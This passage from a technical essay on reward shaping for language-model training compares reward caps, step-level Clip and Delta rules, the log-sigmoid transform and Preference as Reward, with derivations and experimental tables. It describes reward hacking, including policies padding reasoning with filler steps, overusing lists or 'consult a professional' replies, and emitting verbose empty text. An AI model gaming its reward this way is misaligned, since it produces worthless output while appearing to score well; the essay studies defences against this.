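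Pohlen and colleagues combined this compression with human demonstrations and an extra term to stabilise training, and their agent beat an average human on 40 of 42 games. Replacing the compression with Pop-Art made the results significantly worse. *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes compression as the dominant way of handling unclipped Atari rewards. *Optimistic Policy Regularization* (2026) still clips Atari rewards to −1, 0 or 1 during training, but reports the raw scores.

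Compression has no upper limit either. Above about 10,000, the term 0.01z is larger than the square root, so a value of a billion still becomes about 10 million. This is harmless in Atari because researchers want to maximise the score itself, so a huge reward is a real success. With a reward model, a huge reward may well be an error, and both methods would preserve its advantage over an accurate score.

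### What a cap guarantees

Suppose that all rewards lie in an interval from a to a + B, and that a policy π has KL divergence d from the base policy π₀. The average reward under either policy is a plus the integral, over s from a to a + B, of the probability that the reward exceeds s. The gain from optimisation is therefore

E_π[U] − E_π₀[U] = ∫ [P_π(U > s) − P_π₀(U > s)] ds.

The difference in brackets can't exceed the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to any set of responses. By Pinsker's inequality, this distance is at most √(d/2). The interval has length B, so

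E_π[U] − E_π₀[U] ≤ B · √(d/2).

The derivation does not depend on the tails of the original scores. The possible gain goes to zero as the divergence does, so no policy can get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no divergence.

In the Pareto example of the previous section, policies at divergences of 0.08 and 0.00015 nats each raised the average proxy reward by about 20. Capping the scores at 10 keeps them between 1 and 10, so B = 9. The gain is then at most about 1.8 at the first divergence and 0.08 at the second. The policies in that example would gain less than these limits. The first moves 1% of its probability to responses that averaged 2,000 points before the cap. With the cap, those responses score 10 each, compared with an average of 1.9 under the base policy, so the mean rises by only about 0.08.

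The formula requires a floor as well as a cap. Pareto scores already have a floor of 1, but the developer may have to clip other scores at both ends.

A cap also means that no two rewards differ by more than B, so the KL-penalised optimum can multiply a response's probability by at most exp(B/β). With B = 2 and β = 0.5, the factor is at most e⁴, or about 55. An erroneous response with a base probability of one in a million therefore stays below 55 in a million, however large its error. With β = 0.1, the limit rises to e²⁰, or about 485 million, which is too high to constrain that response. Protection therefore requires both a cap and a large enough β, since the KL penalty alone fails when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed.

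### Errors that tie with real quality

The bound applies to the proxy reward and doesn't establish how much of the gain is true value. Every response that would score above the cap gets the same reward, whether its score came from an error in the proxy or from the response's quality.

Suppose the true value V is standard normal under the base policy, and the error X is 100 for one response in 1,000 and 0 for the rest, regardless of V. If we clip the proxy reward U = V + X at c and let β go to 0, the optimal policy gives only responses with U ≥ c. These all receive the maximum reward, c, so they keep their relative probabilities from the base policy. Best-of-n with random tie-breaking leads to the same distribution when n is large.

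Practically every erroneous response passes the cap, and these responses have an average true value of 0. The policy's average is therefore

E[V | U ≥ c] ≈ 0.999 · φ(c) / (0.999 · [1 − Φ(c)] + 0.001),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ(c) is the probability of a value below c.

| Cap c | Mean true value | Share of responses with the error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3 | 4% |
| 2.5 | 2.4 | 14% |
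| 3 | 1.9 | 43% |
| 4 | 0.13 | 97% |

As the cap rises, the correctly scored responses that reach it are better but rarer, while the erroneous ones remain just as common. Between caps of 3 and 4, the share of erroneous responses grows from slightly less than half to nearly all. The best cap is about 2.44, which is also the mean true value it produces. The two match because lowering a cap c slightly admits responses whose true value is about c, which raises the mean only while c is above it.

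The best cap depends on how common the errors are, which a developer usually doesn't know. If one response in 100 had the error, the best cap would be about 1.7, with a mean true value of 1.7. A developer who had set the cap at 2.5, believing errors were ten times rarer, would get a mean true value of only 1.1. The cap does make the size of these extreme errors irrelevant, so an error of a billion would give the same results as an error of 100.

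With a cap of c = 2.5, the policy ends up 4.9 nats from the base policy and has a mean true value of 2.4. Without a cap, the optimal policy at the same divergence gives an erroneous response about 79% of the time and has a mean true value of 0.08.

With enough further optimisation, the uncapped policy would recover in this example. Its erroneous responses score 100 + V, so better ones still score higher than worse ones. Its mean true value reaches 2.4 at about 9.9 nats and keeps rising, while the capped policy's stays at 2.4 however far optimisation continues. The uncapped policy can recover because the error is 100 for every erroneous response. If the error sizes followed a heavy-tailed distribution, stronger selection would favour larger errors instead of better responses.

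These results assume that the error is persistent. Suppose instead that random noise affects one scoring in 1,000, whatever the response. With a cap of 2.5, a response with a true value of 0 would then average 0.0025 over many scorings, and an excellent response would average close to 2.5. Averaging would separate them easily, and no single scoring could cause a huge update. Clipping therefore works well against heavy-tailed noise, provided that it comes before the averaging. It also limits the damage from persistent error, but a response that reaches the cap through error gets the same score as an excellent one.

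### When extreme values are real

Kwa and colleagues object to clipping in cases like the stock-trading agent, where extreme profits are real. If its rewards stop at fixed limits, the agent has no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account.

Suppose one strategy earns 1 every day, while another earns 2 on 999 days out of 1,000 and loses 5,000 on the remaining day. The second loses about 3 a day on average. If a developer clips the rewards to [−5, 5], the second strategy appears to earn 1.99 a day, and the agent will prefer it to the safe one. Removing the lower limit solves this problem, since the loss of 5,000 then counts in full. But with a cap on gains alone, the agent will still undervalue the opposite strategy, which loses 1 on 999 days and earns 5,000 on the remaining day. That strategy earns about 4 a day on average but appears to lose about 1.

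The objection is strong when extreme scores come mainly from true value. A trading account records profit almost exactly, so an enormous profit is very likely real, and clipping it discards the most important information in the data. The objection is much weaker for a reward model fitted to comparisons between responses. Comparisons hardly constrain very high scores, so a score far above the rest comes more from the model's extrapolation than from labellers' judgements.

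Even there, Kwa and colleagues warn that clipping the unbounded rewards typically used to train language models could introduce a new misspecification. They contrast this with Atari, where they say clipping does no harm because the score was never quite the intended goal. The Bowling and Ms. Pac-Man examples suggest that this slightly understates the harm clipping can do.

### Capping rewards for each step of reasoning

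Limiting each reward does not limit the total if a policy can collect any number of them. This issue arises when language models solve mathematical problems in steps. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) distinguishes outcome-level rewards, which arrive once at the end of a response, from step-level rewards, which arrive after each reasoning step and add up. Step-level rewards usually come from a process reward model, which estimates whether the reasoning so far is correct.

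*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) combined a process reward model, which never gave a step more than 1, with a reward for a correct final answer. The language model learned to write many short steps that contributed nothing, and eventually steps of a single word or emoji. In one solution, steps such as "Understand pattern." scored up to 0.98, and the near-empty steps that came later still scored between 0.12 and 0.20. Each error was small but persistent, and the policy could repeat it any number of times, so this solution's total reached 146.42.

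Gao, Xu and colleagues proposed two remedies. Clip, the first, subtracts a threshold η from each step's score r and sets any positive result to zero:

min(r − η, 0).

With a suitable threshold, most steps get zero reward and poor ones get a negative reward, so the total can't exceed zero. If the threshold η is 0.5, 100 filler steps that score 0.12 each would add 12 points to a plain sum but subtract 38 under Clip. Redundant steps that score above the threshold don't lower the total, so a padded solution can still tie with a concise one.

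Their other rule, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the score of the next step. For a solution of K steps with scores r₁, r₂, …, the rewards are

r₁ − r₂, r₂ − r₃, …, r₍K−2₎ − r₍K−1₎, r₍K−1₎, 0.

The last step gets no process reward because the reward for the final answer already covers it. When the process rewards are added up, every term cancels except r₁, so the total is at most 1, however many steps the solution has. For example, four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 get rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.7 and 0, which add up to 0.9. Adding 100 filler steps at the end would not change the total.

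Under Delta, the training algorithm credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step on, which equals the step's own score. Good steps after the first therefore get credit too, and later padding can't increase that credit.

Gao, Xu and colleagues compared the rules by training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, and testing it on MATH, a benchmark of difficult math problems. "Greedy" means the model always chose the most probable next token, and "sampled" means it chose each token at random according to the probabilities it assigned.

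| Reward in training | Greedy accuracy (%) | Sampled accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90 | 16.79 |
| Correct answer only | 30.58 | 27.05 |
| With process scores, after 1 epoch | 11.16 | 14.68 |
| With normalised process scores, after 2 epochs | 29.66 | 27.14 |
| With normalised process scores, after 5 epochs | 12.36 | 12.84 |
| With Clip | 30.30 | 28.40 |
| With Delta | 30.68 | 27.96 |
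| With Clip, then Delta | 31.44 | 28.20 |

When trained on unmodified process scores, the model collapsed within one epoch (one pass through the training data). Normalising the scores only delayed the collapse, as one would expect, since it rescales rewards without limiting their total. With Clip, Delta or both, training remained stable for all five epochs.

The evidence that process scores improve on the answer reward is weaker. The best greedy result is less than one percentage point above training with the answer reward alone, and Clip alone is slightly below that baseline. Gao, Xu and colleagues also trained five other models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters with the combined rule. Among the 7-billion-parameter models, greedy accuracy on MATH rose by 3 points for the general-purpose model but by only 0.08 points for the strongest mathematical one, from 83.30% to 83.38%.

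These runs also had final answers that could be checked, which most uses of reward models lack. A correct answer earned 5 points, while under Delta the process scores could add at most 1, so exploiting them could not make up for a wrong answer. For an open-ended request, where no such check exists, the capped score is the only reward, and a bad response mistakenly scored at the cap earns as much as a good one.

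## The log-sigmoid transform of preference rewards

A fixed cap on reward can be strict for one prompt and irrelevant for another. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a softer limit that adapts to each prompt. They replace the reward model's score r(x, y) with

u(x, y) = log σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)),

where r_ref(x) is the score of a reference response to the same prompt and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The logistic function always lies between 0 and 1, so u is always negative, and it approaches 0 as the score rises.

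### Deriving the formula

Suppose that each response is either good or not, and that we want a policy that produces only the base policy's good responses, in their original proportions. We could get it by drawing responses from the base policy and throwing away any that a judge doesn't consider good. By Bayes' rule, the responses that remain follow the distribution

π_target(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · p(good | x, y) / p(good | x).

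Wang and colleagues control the strength of this selection by raising p(good | x, y) to the power 1/β. Setting β = 1 leaves the probability unchanged, while β = 0.5 squares it, as if each response had to pass two independent judgements.

Training with a KL penalty leads to a policy proportional to π₀ · exp(u/β), where u is whatever reward the developer chooses. This equals the target policy if exp(u/β) = p(good | x, y)^(1/β), and therefore if

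u(x, y) = log p(good | x, y).

Wang and colleagues count a response as "good" if a labeller would prefer it to the reference response. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the probability of this preference is σ(r(x, y) − r_ref(x)). The transform is the logarithm of that probability.

If p is the probability that a response beats the reference, then exp(r − r_ref) = p/(1 − p), which is the odds of winning. Training on the raw score therefore weights each response by its odds of winning, while training on the transformed score weights it by p. Unlike p, the odds grow without limit as a win becomes more certain.

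Wang and colleagues illustrate the difference with two responses, one that beats the reference 99% of the time (odds of 99) and one that beats it 99.9% of the time (odds of 999). With β = 1, training on the raw score raises the second response's probability relative to the first by a factor of about 10 over the base policy. Training on the transformed score raises it by a factor of 0.999/0.99, or about 1.01. If the reference is already a good response, people would hardly notice the difference between these two, and the reward model probably can't detect it reliably either.

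In practice β is much smaller than 1, which widens the contrast. Wang and colleagues trained for helpfulness with β from about 0.09 to 0.29 for the raw score and from about 0.02 to 0.14 for the transformed score. At the smallest β in each range, the optimal policy would favour the 99.9% response by a factor of about 250 billion under the raw score and about 1.6 under the transform.

The table shows how quickly the returns diminish. The centred reward is r − r_ref, and each extra point of raw score adds 1 to the untransformed reward.

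| Centred reward | Chance of beating the reference | Transformed reward | Gain from one more point |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 0.7% | −5.01 | 0.99 |
| −2 | 12% | −2.13 | 0.81 |
| 0 | 50% | −0.69 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 88% | −0.13 | 0.08 |
| 5 | 99.3% | −0.007 | 0.004 |
| 10 | 99.995% | −0.00005 | 0.00003 |

When the raw reward is well below the reference, the transformed reward rises almost one-for-one with it. Above the reference, further increases soon add very little, so the policy gains more by improving its poor responses than by raising scores that are already high.

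### Why the score needs a reference

If a reward model is trained on individual responses labelled good or bad, its scores are already the log odds that a response is good, so u = log σ(r) would be correct without centring on a reference. A score fitted to comparisons contains an arbitrary constant C(x) for each prompt. Without centring, the same response could be rated almost certainly good or almost certainly bad, depending on that constant.

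If we skipped this step and used log σ(r) for every prompt, the transform would barely change the scores on a prompt where they lie around −6, because log σ(r) ≈ r there. On a prompt whose scores run from 3 to 5, the two-point difference would shrink to 0.04, and training would do little to improve the policy even if all those responses were poor.

Wang and colleagues tested centring and the log-sigmoid separately and together on the helpfulness task. Centring alone did not change performance, as the theory predicts. The log-sigmoid alone, with a reference of 0 for every prompt, did worse than the raw score, while the two combined did better.

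The reference score determines where the returns start to diminish. Wang and colleagues recommend a score that represents a good response, that the policy can achieve, and at which the reward model still makes meaningful predictions. For harmlessness, they used variations of "I can't answer that" as the reference response, since a refusal is harmless enough. Because a refusal isn't a suitable standard for helpfulness, they instead used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the base policy's helpfulness scores on each prompt.

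### Experiments with one reward

Wang and colleagues used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, which contain about 44,000 and 42,000 comparisons between final replies in a dialogue. For each dataset, they trained a reward model on half the comparisons and took prompts for reinforcement learning from the other half. The reward models were based on T5-base, a language model with 220 million parameters. The policy was PaLM-2-XXS, a small Google language model, which they first fine-tuned on the preferred replies from the helpfulness data. They then trained it with PPO for 20,000 steps at each of eight KL coefficients for helpfulness and six for harmlessness, once with the raw score and once with the transform.

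Two other models evaluated the results. One was a reward model based on the much larger T5-XXL. A response won on helpfulness if it scored above the 85th percentile of the base policy's responses, and on harmlessness if it scored above the 95th. The other was PaLM-2 medium, which compared each response with a random one from the base policy eight times in each order. The majority decided the winner.

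The policies trained on the transformed reward won more often than those trained on the raw score under both evaluators, T5-XXL and PaLM-2, at every KL divergence from the base policy. The T5-XXL result is weaker evidence because that evaluator was trained on the same comparisons as the reward model used to train the policies, so it could have the same errors. For helpfulness, its definition of a win also resembles the transform's goal, which is to get responses past the 85th percentile rather than to raise the average score. However, Wang and colleagues report similar results with other percentiles, and neither concern applies to PaLM-2.

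To see where the gains came from, the researchers compared policies at roughly equal KL divergence. The transform produced fewer very low and very high scores. Plotting the training reward model's scores against T5-XXL's also showed milder overoptimisation with the transform, most clearly among high-scoring responses.

Wang and colleagues then counted how often policies used two shortcuts that the reward models favoured. For helpfulness, the shortcut was to format the answer as a list. For harmlessness, it was to tell the user to consult a professional. They found the second shortcut by sorting the replies of a heavily optimised policy into topics. One topic dominated, and they counted the replies that contained any of its words for professions, such as therapist, doctor and lawyer. Policies trained on the raw score used both shortcuts more often as they moved away from the base policy, while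 the transform reduced both substantially. A preference for lists is a persistent error but probably a moderate one, so these results support using the transform against ordinary biases but do not show how well it works against extreme errors.

A later comparison was less favourable to the log-sigmoid. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a win rate of 47.56% with the log-sigmoid and 70.81% with a centred sigmoid.

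### Adding several rewards

Developers often want responses to be good in several ways at once, for example helpful and harmless. The usual method is to add the raw scores, perhaps with weights. Wang and colleagues instead add the transformed scores:

u(x, y) = log σ(r₁ − r₁_ref) + log σ(r₂ − r₂_ref) + …

A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product. If the judgements of the separate properties are independent for a given prompt and response, the product is the probability that the response is good on all of them, so the sum acts as a logical AND.

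In the paper's example, one response beats the reference 90% of the time on each of two properties, while another beats it 45% of the time on the first and 99% on the second. The odds multiply to 81 in both cases (9 × 9 and 0.82 × 99), so the two responses have the same sum of raw scores. Their probabilities of being good on both properties are 0.81 and 0.4455, so with β = 1 the transformed sum favours the first response by a factor of about 1.8.

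The independence assumption can fail, for instance when two reward models measure almost the same property. The product then counts that property twice, as if β were smaller for it than for the other properties.

Wang and colleagues tested the sum of transformed scores with PPO and with best-of-n for n up to 191. They compared it with the most successful of nine weighted sums of the raw scores, counting a response as a win if it exceeded the base policy's median on both properties. The sum of transformed scores won more often with both methods.

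The best-of-n result isolates the effect of the logical AND, because the transform can't affect best-of-n with a single reward but can change which response has the higher sum when there are two. The same effect probably explains the transform's advantage in PPO runs that stayed close to the base policy, where reward hacking was rare. Farther from the base policy, the gap between the two methods became much larger. The policies trained on a weighted sum reached very high harmlessness scores, and they kept their helpfulness scores up by exploiting the helpfulness model more than policies trained for helpfulness alone did.

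### Huge overestimates

Wang and colleagues did not measure the tails of their reward models' errors, so how the transform handles extreme errors has to be inferred from the formula.

Suppose a good response has a centred reward of 5 and an error gives a useless one a centred reward of 1,000. The transformed rewards are −0.007 and practically 0. The useless response then gets 0.7% more weight than the good one with β = 1, and about 40% more with β = 0.02. Under the raw score, it would get e⁹⁹⁵ times the weight even with β = 1.

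The protection is weaker if the policy's good responses are only slightly better than the reference. With a centred reward of 2 for the good response, the useless one is favoured by a factor of 1.14 at β = 1 and about 570 at β = 0.02. As with a hard cap, limiting the reward works only if the KL coefficient β is large enough.

The transform also rules out the policies in Kwa and colleagues' first theorem, which get an arbitrarily high reward with almost no KL divergence. The earlier bound for clipped rewards needed a floor as well as a cap, and u has no floor. But we can choose any limit K and treat the part of u below −K separately. If d is the KL divergence of the policy π from the base policy, this gives

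E_π[u] − E_π₀[u] ≤ K · √(d/2) + E_π₀[max(−u − K, 0)].

The last term is the average amount by which the base policy's rewards fall below −K. If the base policy's average reward is finite, we can make that term as small as we like by choosing a large enough K, and then make the first term as small as we like by choosing a small enough d. The possible gain therefore goes to zero as the divergence does, however heavy the upper tail of the original scores is.

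Like a hard cap, the transform treats an overestimated reward the same way as one earned by a real success. Its derivation assumes that σ(r − r_ref) is the true probability of a win, and doesn't allow for that probability being wrong when the reward is wrong.

Some evidence suggests that scores become less informative as they rise. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) analyses 10,000 responses for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Correct responses had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect ones often had a larger variance, so most of the highest-scoring responses may be incorrect. For example, suppose half the responses are correct, with scores of mean 1 and standard deviation 1, and half are incorrect, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. Two-thirds of the responses scoring 2 are correct, but only 1.5%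 of those scoring 5. Flattening the reward above the reference removes most of the incentive to move from 2 to 5, but a score of 5 still earns slightly more reward, even though a response scoring 2 is more likely to be correct.

The transform protects best-of-n somewhat when there are several rewards, but not when there is only one. Suppose a response mistakenly gets a helpfulness score of 1,000 and has a harmlessness score 8 points below the reference. Summing the raw scores would put it far ahead of every other response. The transformed sum is about −8, because the helpfulness term can't exceed 0, so a response that is 2 points above both references ranks higher, with a sum of −0.25.

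### Huge underestimates

Below the reference, the transform barely reduces the reward model's errors. If a response deserves a centred reward of 2 but gets −10, its transformed reward falls from −0.13 to −10. With β = 1, this reduces its weight in the optimal policy by a factor of about 19,000, compared with about 160,000 for the raw score. An error of −1,000 would remove the response from the policy.

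Underestimating a good response usually harms the final policy less than overestimating a bad one, because the policy loses one good response and can produce others. The harm is greater if the reward model underestimates a whole class of good responses, such as very short answers. It is also greater when several rewards are added, because a single mistaken score far below its reference can rule out a response that scores well on the others, and each additional reward model could produce such a score.

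The transform also penalises responses whose scores are noisy, because it flattens gains but not losses. If a response ties with the reference and always gets a centred reward of 0, its transformed reward is −0.69. If noise makes the centred reward +10 half the time and −10 the other half, the average is still 0, but the average transformed reward is −5. Averaging more of the transformed scores does not remove this bias. A single reward model that returns the same score every time avoids the problem, but human ratings or a language model acting as a judge might not.

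A related transform gives some idea of how much each side of the curve contributes. Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues (2025), in *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models*, adapt a function from economic models of consumption. In the version they selected, a score above a threshold τ becomes log(r − τ + 1), and a score below it becomes 2(r − τ), which doubles the penalty for bad responses. They applied this to a harmlessness score, added an untransformed helpfulness score, and trained Gemma 2B on the total. In comparisons judged by a larger Gemma model, excluding ties, the new policy beat one trained on the sum of the untransformed scores 75% of the time for harmlessness and 52% for helpfulness.

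Maura-Rivero and colleagues then switched off one side of the transform at a time. The table counts a tie as half a win.

| Transform of the harmlessness score | Preferred for harmlessness | Preferred for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides | 61% | 52% |
| Logarithm above the threshold only | 57% | 27% |
| Doubled penalty below the threshold only | 57% | 59% |

Without the doubled penalty, the policy often avoided answering the question, and its helpfulness collapsed. Without the logarithm, it became slightly less harmless and more helpful. In this experiment, being strict about low scores mattered more than flattening high ones. An upper limit may still be needed when scores contain extreme overestimates, but nothing suggests that these scores did.

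If the scores had extreme errors, a logarithm would be a weaker defence than the log-sigmoid because it keeps growing with the score. Under a KL penalty with coefficient β, it weights a response with a high score r by about r^(1/β). If the scores have a Pareto tail, with the probability of exceeding x falling as 1/x², the average weight is infinite for any β of 0.5 or less, and the training objective has no optimal policy. The log-sigmoid avoids this because its weights never exceed 1.

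### What a heavy tail does to the reference

The reference for helpfulness introduces a further dependence on the tails. To estimate the 85th percentile, Wang and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt from the base policy, scored them, and calculated their mean and standard deviation. They trained two models to predict these quantities from the prompt, and set

r_ref(x) = predicted mean + s · predicted standard deviation.

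This assumes that the scores for each prompt follow a normal distribution, for which s is about 1.04 at the 85th percentile. Means and standard deviations are sensitive to outliers, so extreme errors in the sample could move the reference meant to limit them. The calculations below are again inference.

Suppose 63 of the 64 scores have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the remaining score, for a bad response, is 100 because of an error. The mean of all 64 is 1.6 and the standard deviation is 12.5, so the estimated reference is 14.6 instead of about 1. The ordinary responses lie far below it, on the straight part of the curve, where the transform has no effect. The bad response gets a transformed reward of 0, while an ordinary response with a score of 0 gets −14.6. With β = 1, this increases the weight of the bad response relative to the ordinary one by a factor of about 2 million,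 compared with less than 4 if the reference were correct.

Larger errors make this worse, because an outlier of size A raises the estimated reference by about 0.15A. The reward for the error then grows in proportion to the error instead of staying within a small constant. A low outlier also raises the reference, because it increases the standard deviation more than it lowers the mean. A single score of −100 in the same sample would give a reference of 11.4.

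The two prediction models should reduce the effect, because they smooth across prompts. If one prompt in 100 had an outlier of 100 and nothing in the prompts distinguished it, the predicted reference would rise by only about 0.14 for all of them. The risk is greater if some kinds of prompt regularly produce extreme scores, since the models could learn to predict a high standard deviation for those prompts.

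Very rare errors are less likely to distort the reference. An error that occurs in one response in a million has only a 0.006% chance of appearing among 64 samples. If it doesn't appear, it doesn't affect the reference, and if optimisation later finds the response, the transform limits its reward as intended. The transform therefore works better against errors that the base policy almost never produces than against extreme errors that turn up in ordinary sampling.

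Studies of reward scores on single prompts suggest that assuming a normal distribution is often adequate, but far from always. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, scored 5,000 completions of each of two partial solutions to a competition problem. The bulk of each distribution was irregular, but the upper tail closely followed a normal curve. *BEACON* (2025), a method for deciding when to stop sampling responses, reports approximately normal scores on typical prompts but skewed scores on others. The method adjusts its statistical updates because uninformative low scores could badly distort them. *AdaBoN* (2025) reports that one of its reward models gave strongly left-skewed scores on the vast majority of prompts.

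*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) reports that, with all three reward models it tested, the scores for a single prompt formed two separate clusters, each roughly normal. The authors suspect that this happens because Bradley–Terry training pushes preferred and rejected responses apart. If 80% of the scores centre on 0 and 20% on 6, each with a standard deviation of 1, a normal fit puts the 85th percentile at 3.9, in the gap between the clusters. The correct value is 5.3. If only 10% belong to the upper cluster, the fit gives 2.7, and the correct value is 1.6. Errors of this size change how strict the reference is, but they don't grow without limit as they would with a heavy tail.

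A more robust way to estimate the 85th percentile is to take roughly the tenth-highest score among the same 64 responses. One outlier, however large, can shift that estimate by at most one place in the ranking. Li and colleagues fit a normal curve to the highest scores alone, which would work better when the bulk of the scores is irregularly distributed, but a single extreme score would distort that fit even more than it distorts a fit to the whole sample. *InfAlign* (2024) uses ranks throughout. It replaces each score with a calibrated reward, essentially the fraction of the base policy's responses that score lower. That reward always lies between 0 and 1, and a response with the highest score gets the same reward whether it leads by one point or a million.

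## Clipping, rescaling and sigmoid rewards tested side by side

The log-sigmoid transform rewards a response with the logarithm of its estimated chance of beating a reference response. Fu and colleagues use the chance itself. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), draws M reference responses to the same prompt from the base policy and sets

reward = (1/M) · [σ(r − r₁) + σ(r − r₂) + … + σ(r − r_M)],

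where r is the reward model's score for the policy's response and r₁ to r_M are its scores for the references. Each term is the estimated chance of beating one reference, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1.

For responses well above the reference, the two transforms differ by little more than a constant, because log p is close to p − 1 when p is close to 1. The gap is much larger for responses well below the reference. A response 10 points below it gets −10 from the log-sigmoid and 0.00005 from PAR. PAR therefore limits the effect of underestimates as well as overestimates, so a good response that the reward model scores 1,000 points too low loses at most 1. But PAR also gives a policy little reward for improving a response from terrible to bad.

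Fu and colleagues chose the sigmoid because they think a reward should be bounded and should rise quickly at first, then level off. Training starts from the base policy, where centred rewards are near zero and the sigmoid is steepest. When they left out the centring, both the sigmoid and the similar tanh function gave lower win rates. They also tried a steeper sigmoid shifted 3 points to the right, which stays almost flat until a response scores well above the reference. The policy trained with it improved slowly at first and later began to hack the reward. The number of references mattered much less, since one worked about as well as ten.

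### Large rewards and the critic

The argument for limits on the reward concerns the training algorithm as much as the reward model. PPO trains a second network, the critic, alongside the policy. After each token, the critic predicts the return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come, with later ones discounted slightly. The algorithm then compares successive predictions. If r_t is the reward at token t, V(s_t) the critic's prediction and γ the discount factor, the surprise at that token is

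δ_t = r_t + γ · V(s_{t+1}) − V(s_t).

The advantage is a weighted sum of these surprises, and it determines how strongly PPO raises or lowers the token's probability. PPO receives the reward model's score only at the last token but applies a small KL penalty at every token.

The critic learns by minimising its squared error. If it expects a return of 2 and the response scores 100, the squared error is 9,604, so this one response adds more to the loss than thousands of ordinary responses with errors around 1. Fu and colleagues argue that large rewards therefore stop the critic from learning accurate predictions, which makes the advantages erratic and the policy updates too aggressive. If they are right, an extreme reward can harm training before the policy has learned to exploit it, because it makes the critic's predictions for other responses less accurate.

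They support the argument with a bound on the variance of the return. If every per-token reward lies between −1 and 1, the return can't exceed 1/(1 − γ) in absolute value, so its variance is at most 1/(1 − γ)². With their γ of 0.999, that allows a variance of 1 million, which is far too loose to explain anything. PAR gives its reward only once per response, which implies a much tighter bound. Apart from the KL penalties, the return then lies between 0 and 1, so its variance can't exceed 1/4. Both bounds would also hold for a hard clip to the same range, so neither is a reason to prefer the sigmoid.

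In these runs, the critic's loss was much steadier with PAR than with the raw score. Part of that difference is only a matter of scale, because squared errors are smaller when the critic predicts numbers between 0 and 1.

### Nine rewards after one epoch

Fu and colleagues trained the same policy with each method. They started from Gemma2-2B, a Google language model with 2 billion parameters, and used about 33,000 examples from UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected response. They first fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses, then trained a reward model that agreed with about 70% of the preferences in the test set. Finally, they ran PPO for one epoch with a KL coefficient of 0.005.

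The nine rewards tested included the raw score, PAR and the log-sigmoid. Three others transform the score using statistics collected during training. Clip keeps it within one standard deviation of the running mean, mean–deviation scaling subtracts the running mean and divides by the standard deviation, and min–max scaling maps the lowest score so far to 0 and the highest to 1.

The remaining three change the reward model. WARM averages the weights of several reward models, ODIN separates length from quality during training and uses only the quality score, and Reg adds a squared penalty to the reward model's training loss.

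For each AlpacaEval 2.0 instruction, DeepSeek-V3, a large language model, compared each final policy's answer with the fine-tuned starting model's. The win rates below are adjusted for response length, and a policy as good as the starting model would get 50%. MT-Bench scores answers in a two-turn conversation from 0 to 10.

| Reward | Win rate (%) | Average length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0 | 899 | 4.56 |
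| PAR | 70.8 | 1,207 | 5.06 |
| Min–max scaling | 67.0 | 1,159 | 4.88 |
| Weight averaging (WARM) | 60.7 | 1,073 | 4.73 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6 | 1,556 | 4.82 |
| Raw score | 0.1 | 2,008 | 1.93 |
| Mean–deviation scaling | 0.03 | 3,183 | 1.51 |
| Clip (running window) | 0 | 3,096 | 1.26 |
| Squared penalty (Reg) | 0 | 1,868 | 1.45 |
| Length separation (ODIN) | 0 | 3,672 | 1.36 |

Five of the nine policies were practically useless by the end. In Fu and colleagues' examples of training on the raw score, one policy was asked for slides on chip design in aerospace and wrote a stream of impressive words about silicon, nebulae and celestial gardens. Another was asked to compare the prices of trips to the Caribbean and Las Vegas, and praised the Caribbean's beaches and resorts at length without mentioning a price. ODIN was meant to remove the incentive for long answers but led to the longest answers.

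The gap between PAR and min–max scaling is small. AlpacaEval has 805 instructions, so each win rate has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points from chance alone, and the table gives one figure per method, with no spread across repeated runs. The difference was clearer when Fu and colleagues continued the three most successful runs for a second epoch. The win rates of min–max scaling and WARM declined, while PAR's stayed high.

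All these figures describe the policy at a fixed point in training, so they mostly measure how long each method delays the decline. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that PAR does little to improve the best checkpoint of a run. A developer who could tell when to stop training would therefore lose little by using the raw score. PAR makes it easier to tell when to stop, because its reward levels off while the win rate is still high, and the developer can see the reward level off without running a separate evaluation.

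### Fixed ceilings and moving windows

In a separate test, Fu and colleagues capped scores at a fixed ceiling, such as 5. This reduced reward hacking, and lower ceilings reduced it more. Yet Clip, which also caps high scores, left the policy with a win rate of zero.

Fu and colleagues do not explain the difference. It is probably because Clip's upper limit rises with the policy's scores, though this is an inference. Suppose the scores start with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that the ceiling, one standard deviation above the mean, is 1. The policy then learns to score around 4. Clip averages over the whole run, so when half of the recorded scores come from each stage, the mean is 2, the standard deviation is 2.2 and the ceiling is 4.2. The policy can always earn more by scoring higher than it has so far, and each increase raises the ceiling again. If the ceiling were fixed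 at 5, scoring above 5 would earn no extra reward.

Mean–deviation scaling has no ceiling at all and, like Pop-Art, preserves the advantage of an enormous error.

Min–max scaling also depends on the scores seen so far, so a moving scale can't be the whole explanation. The difference may come from how much each point of raw score adds to the reward. A point always adds 1 inside Clip's window, but under min–max scaling it adds 1 divided by the range between the lowest and highest scores. If that range is 20 points, maximising the scaled reward with a KL coefficient of 0.005 is the same as maximising the raw score with a coefficient of 0.1. Fu and colleagues found that raising the coefficient for the raw score from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate. Min–max scaling may therefore have worked mainly as a stronger KL penalty.

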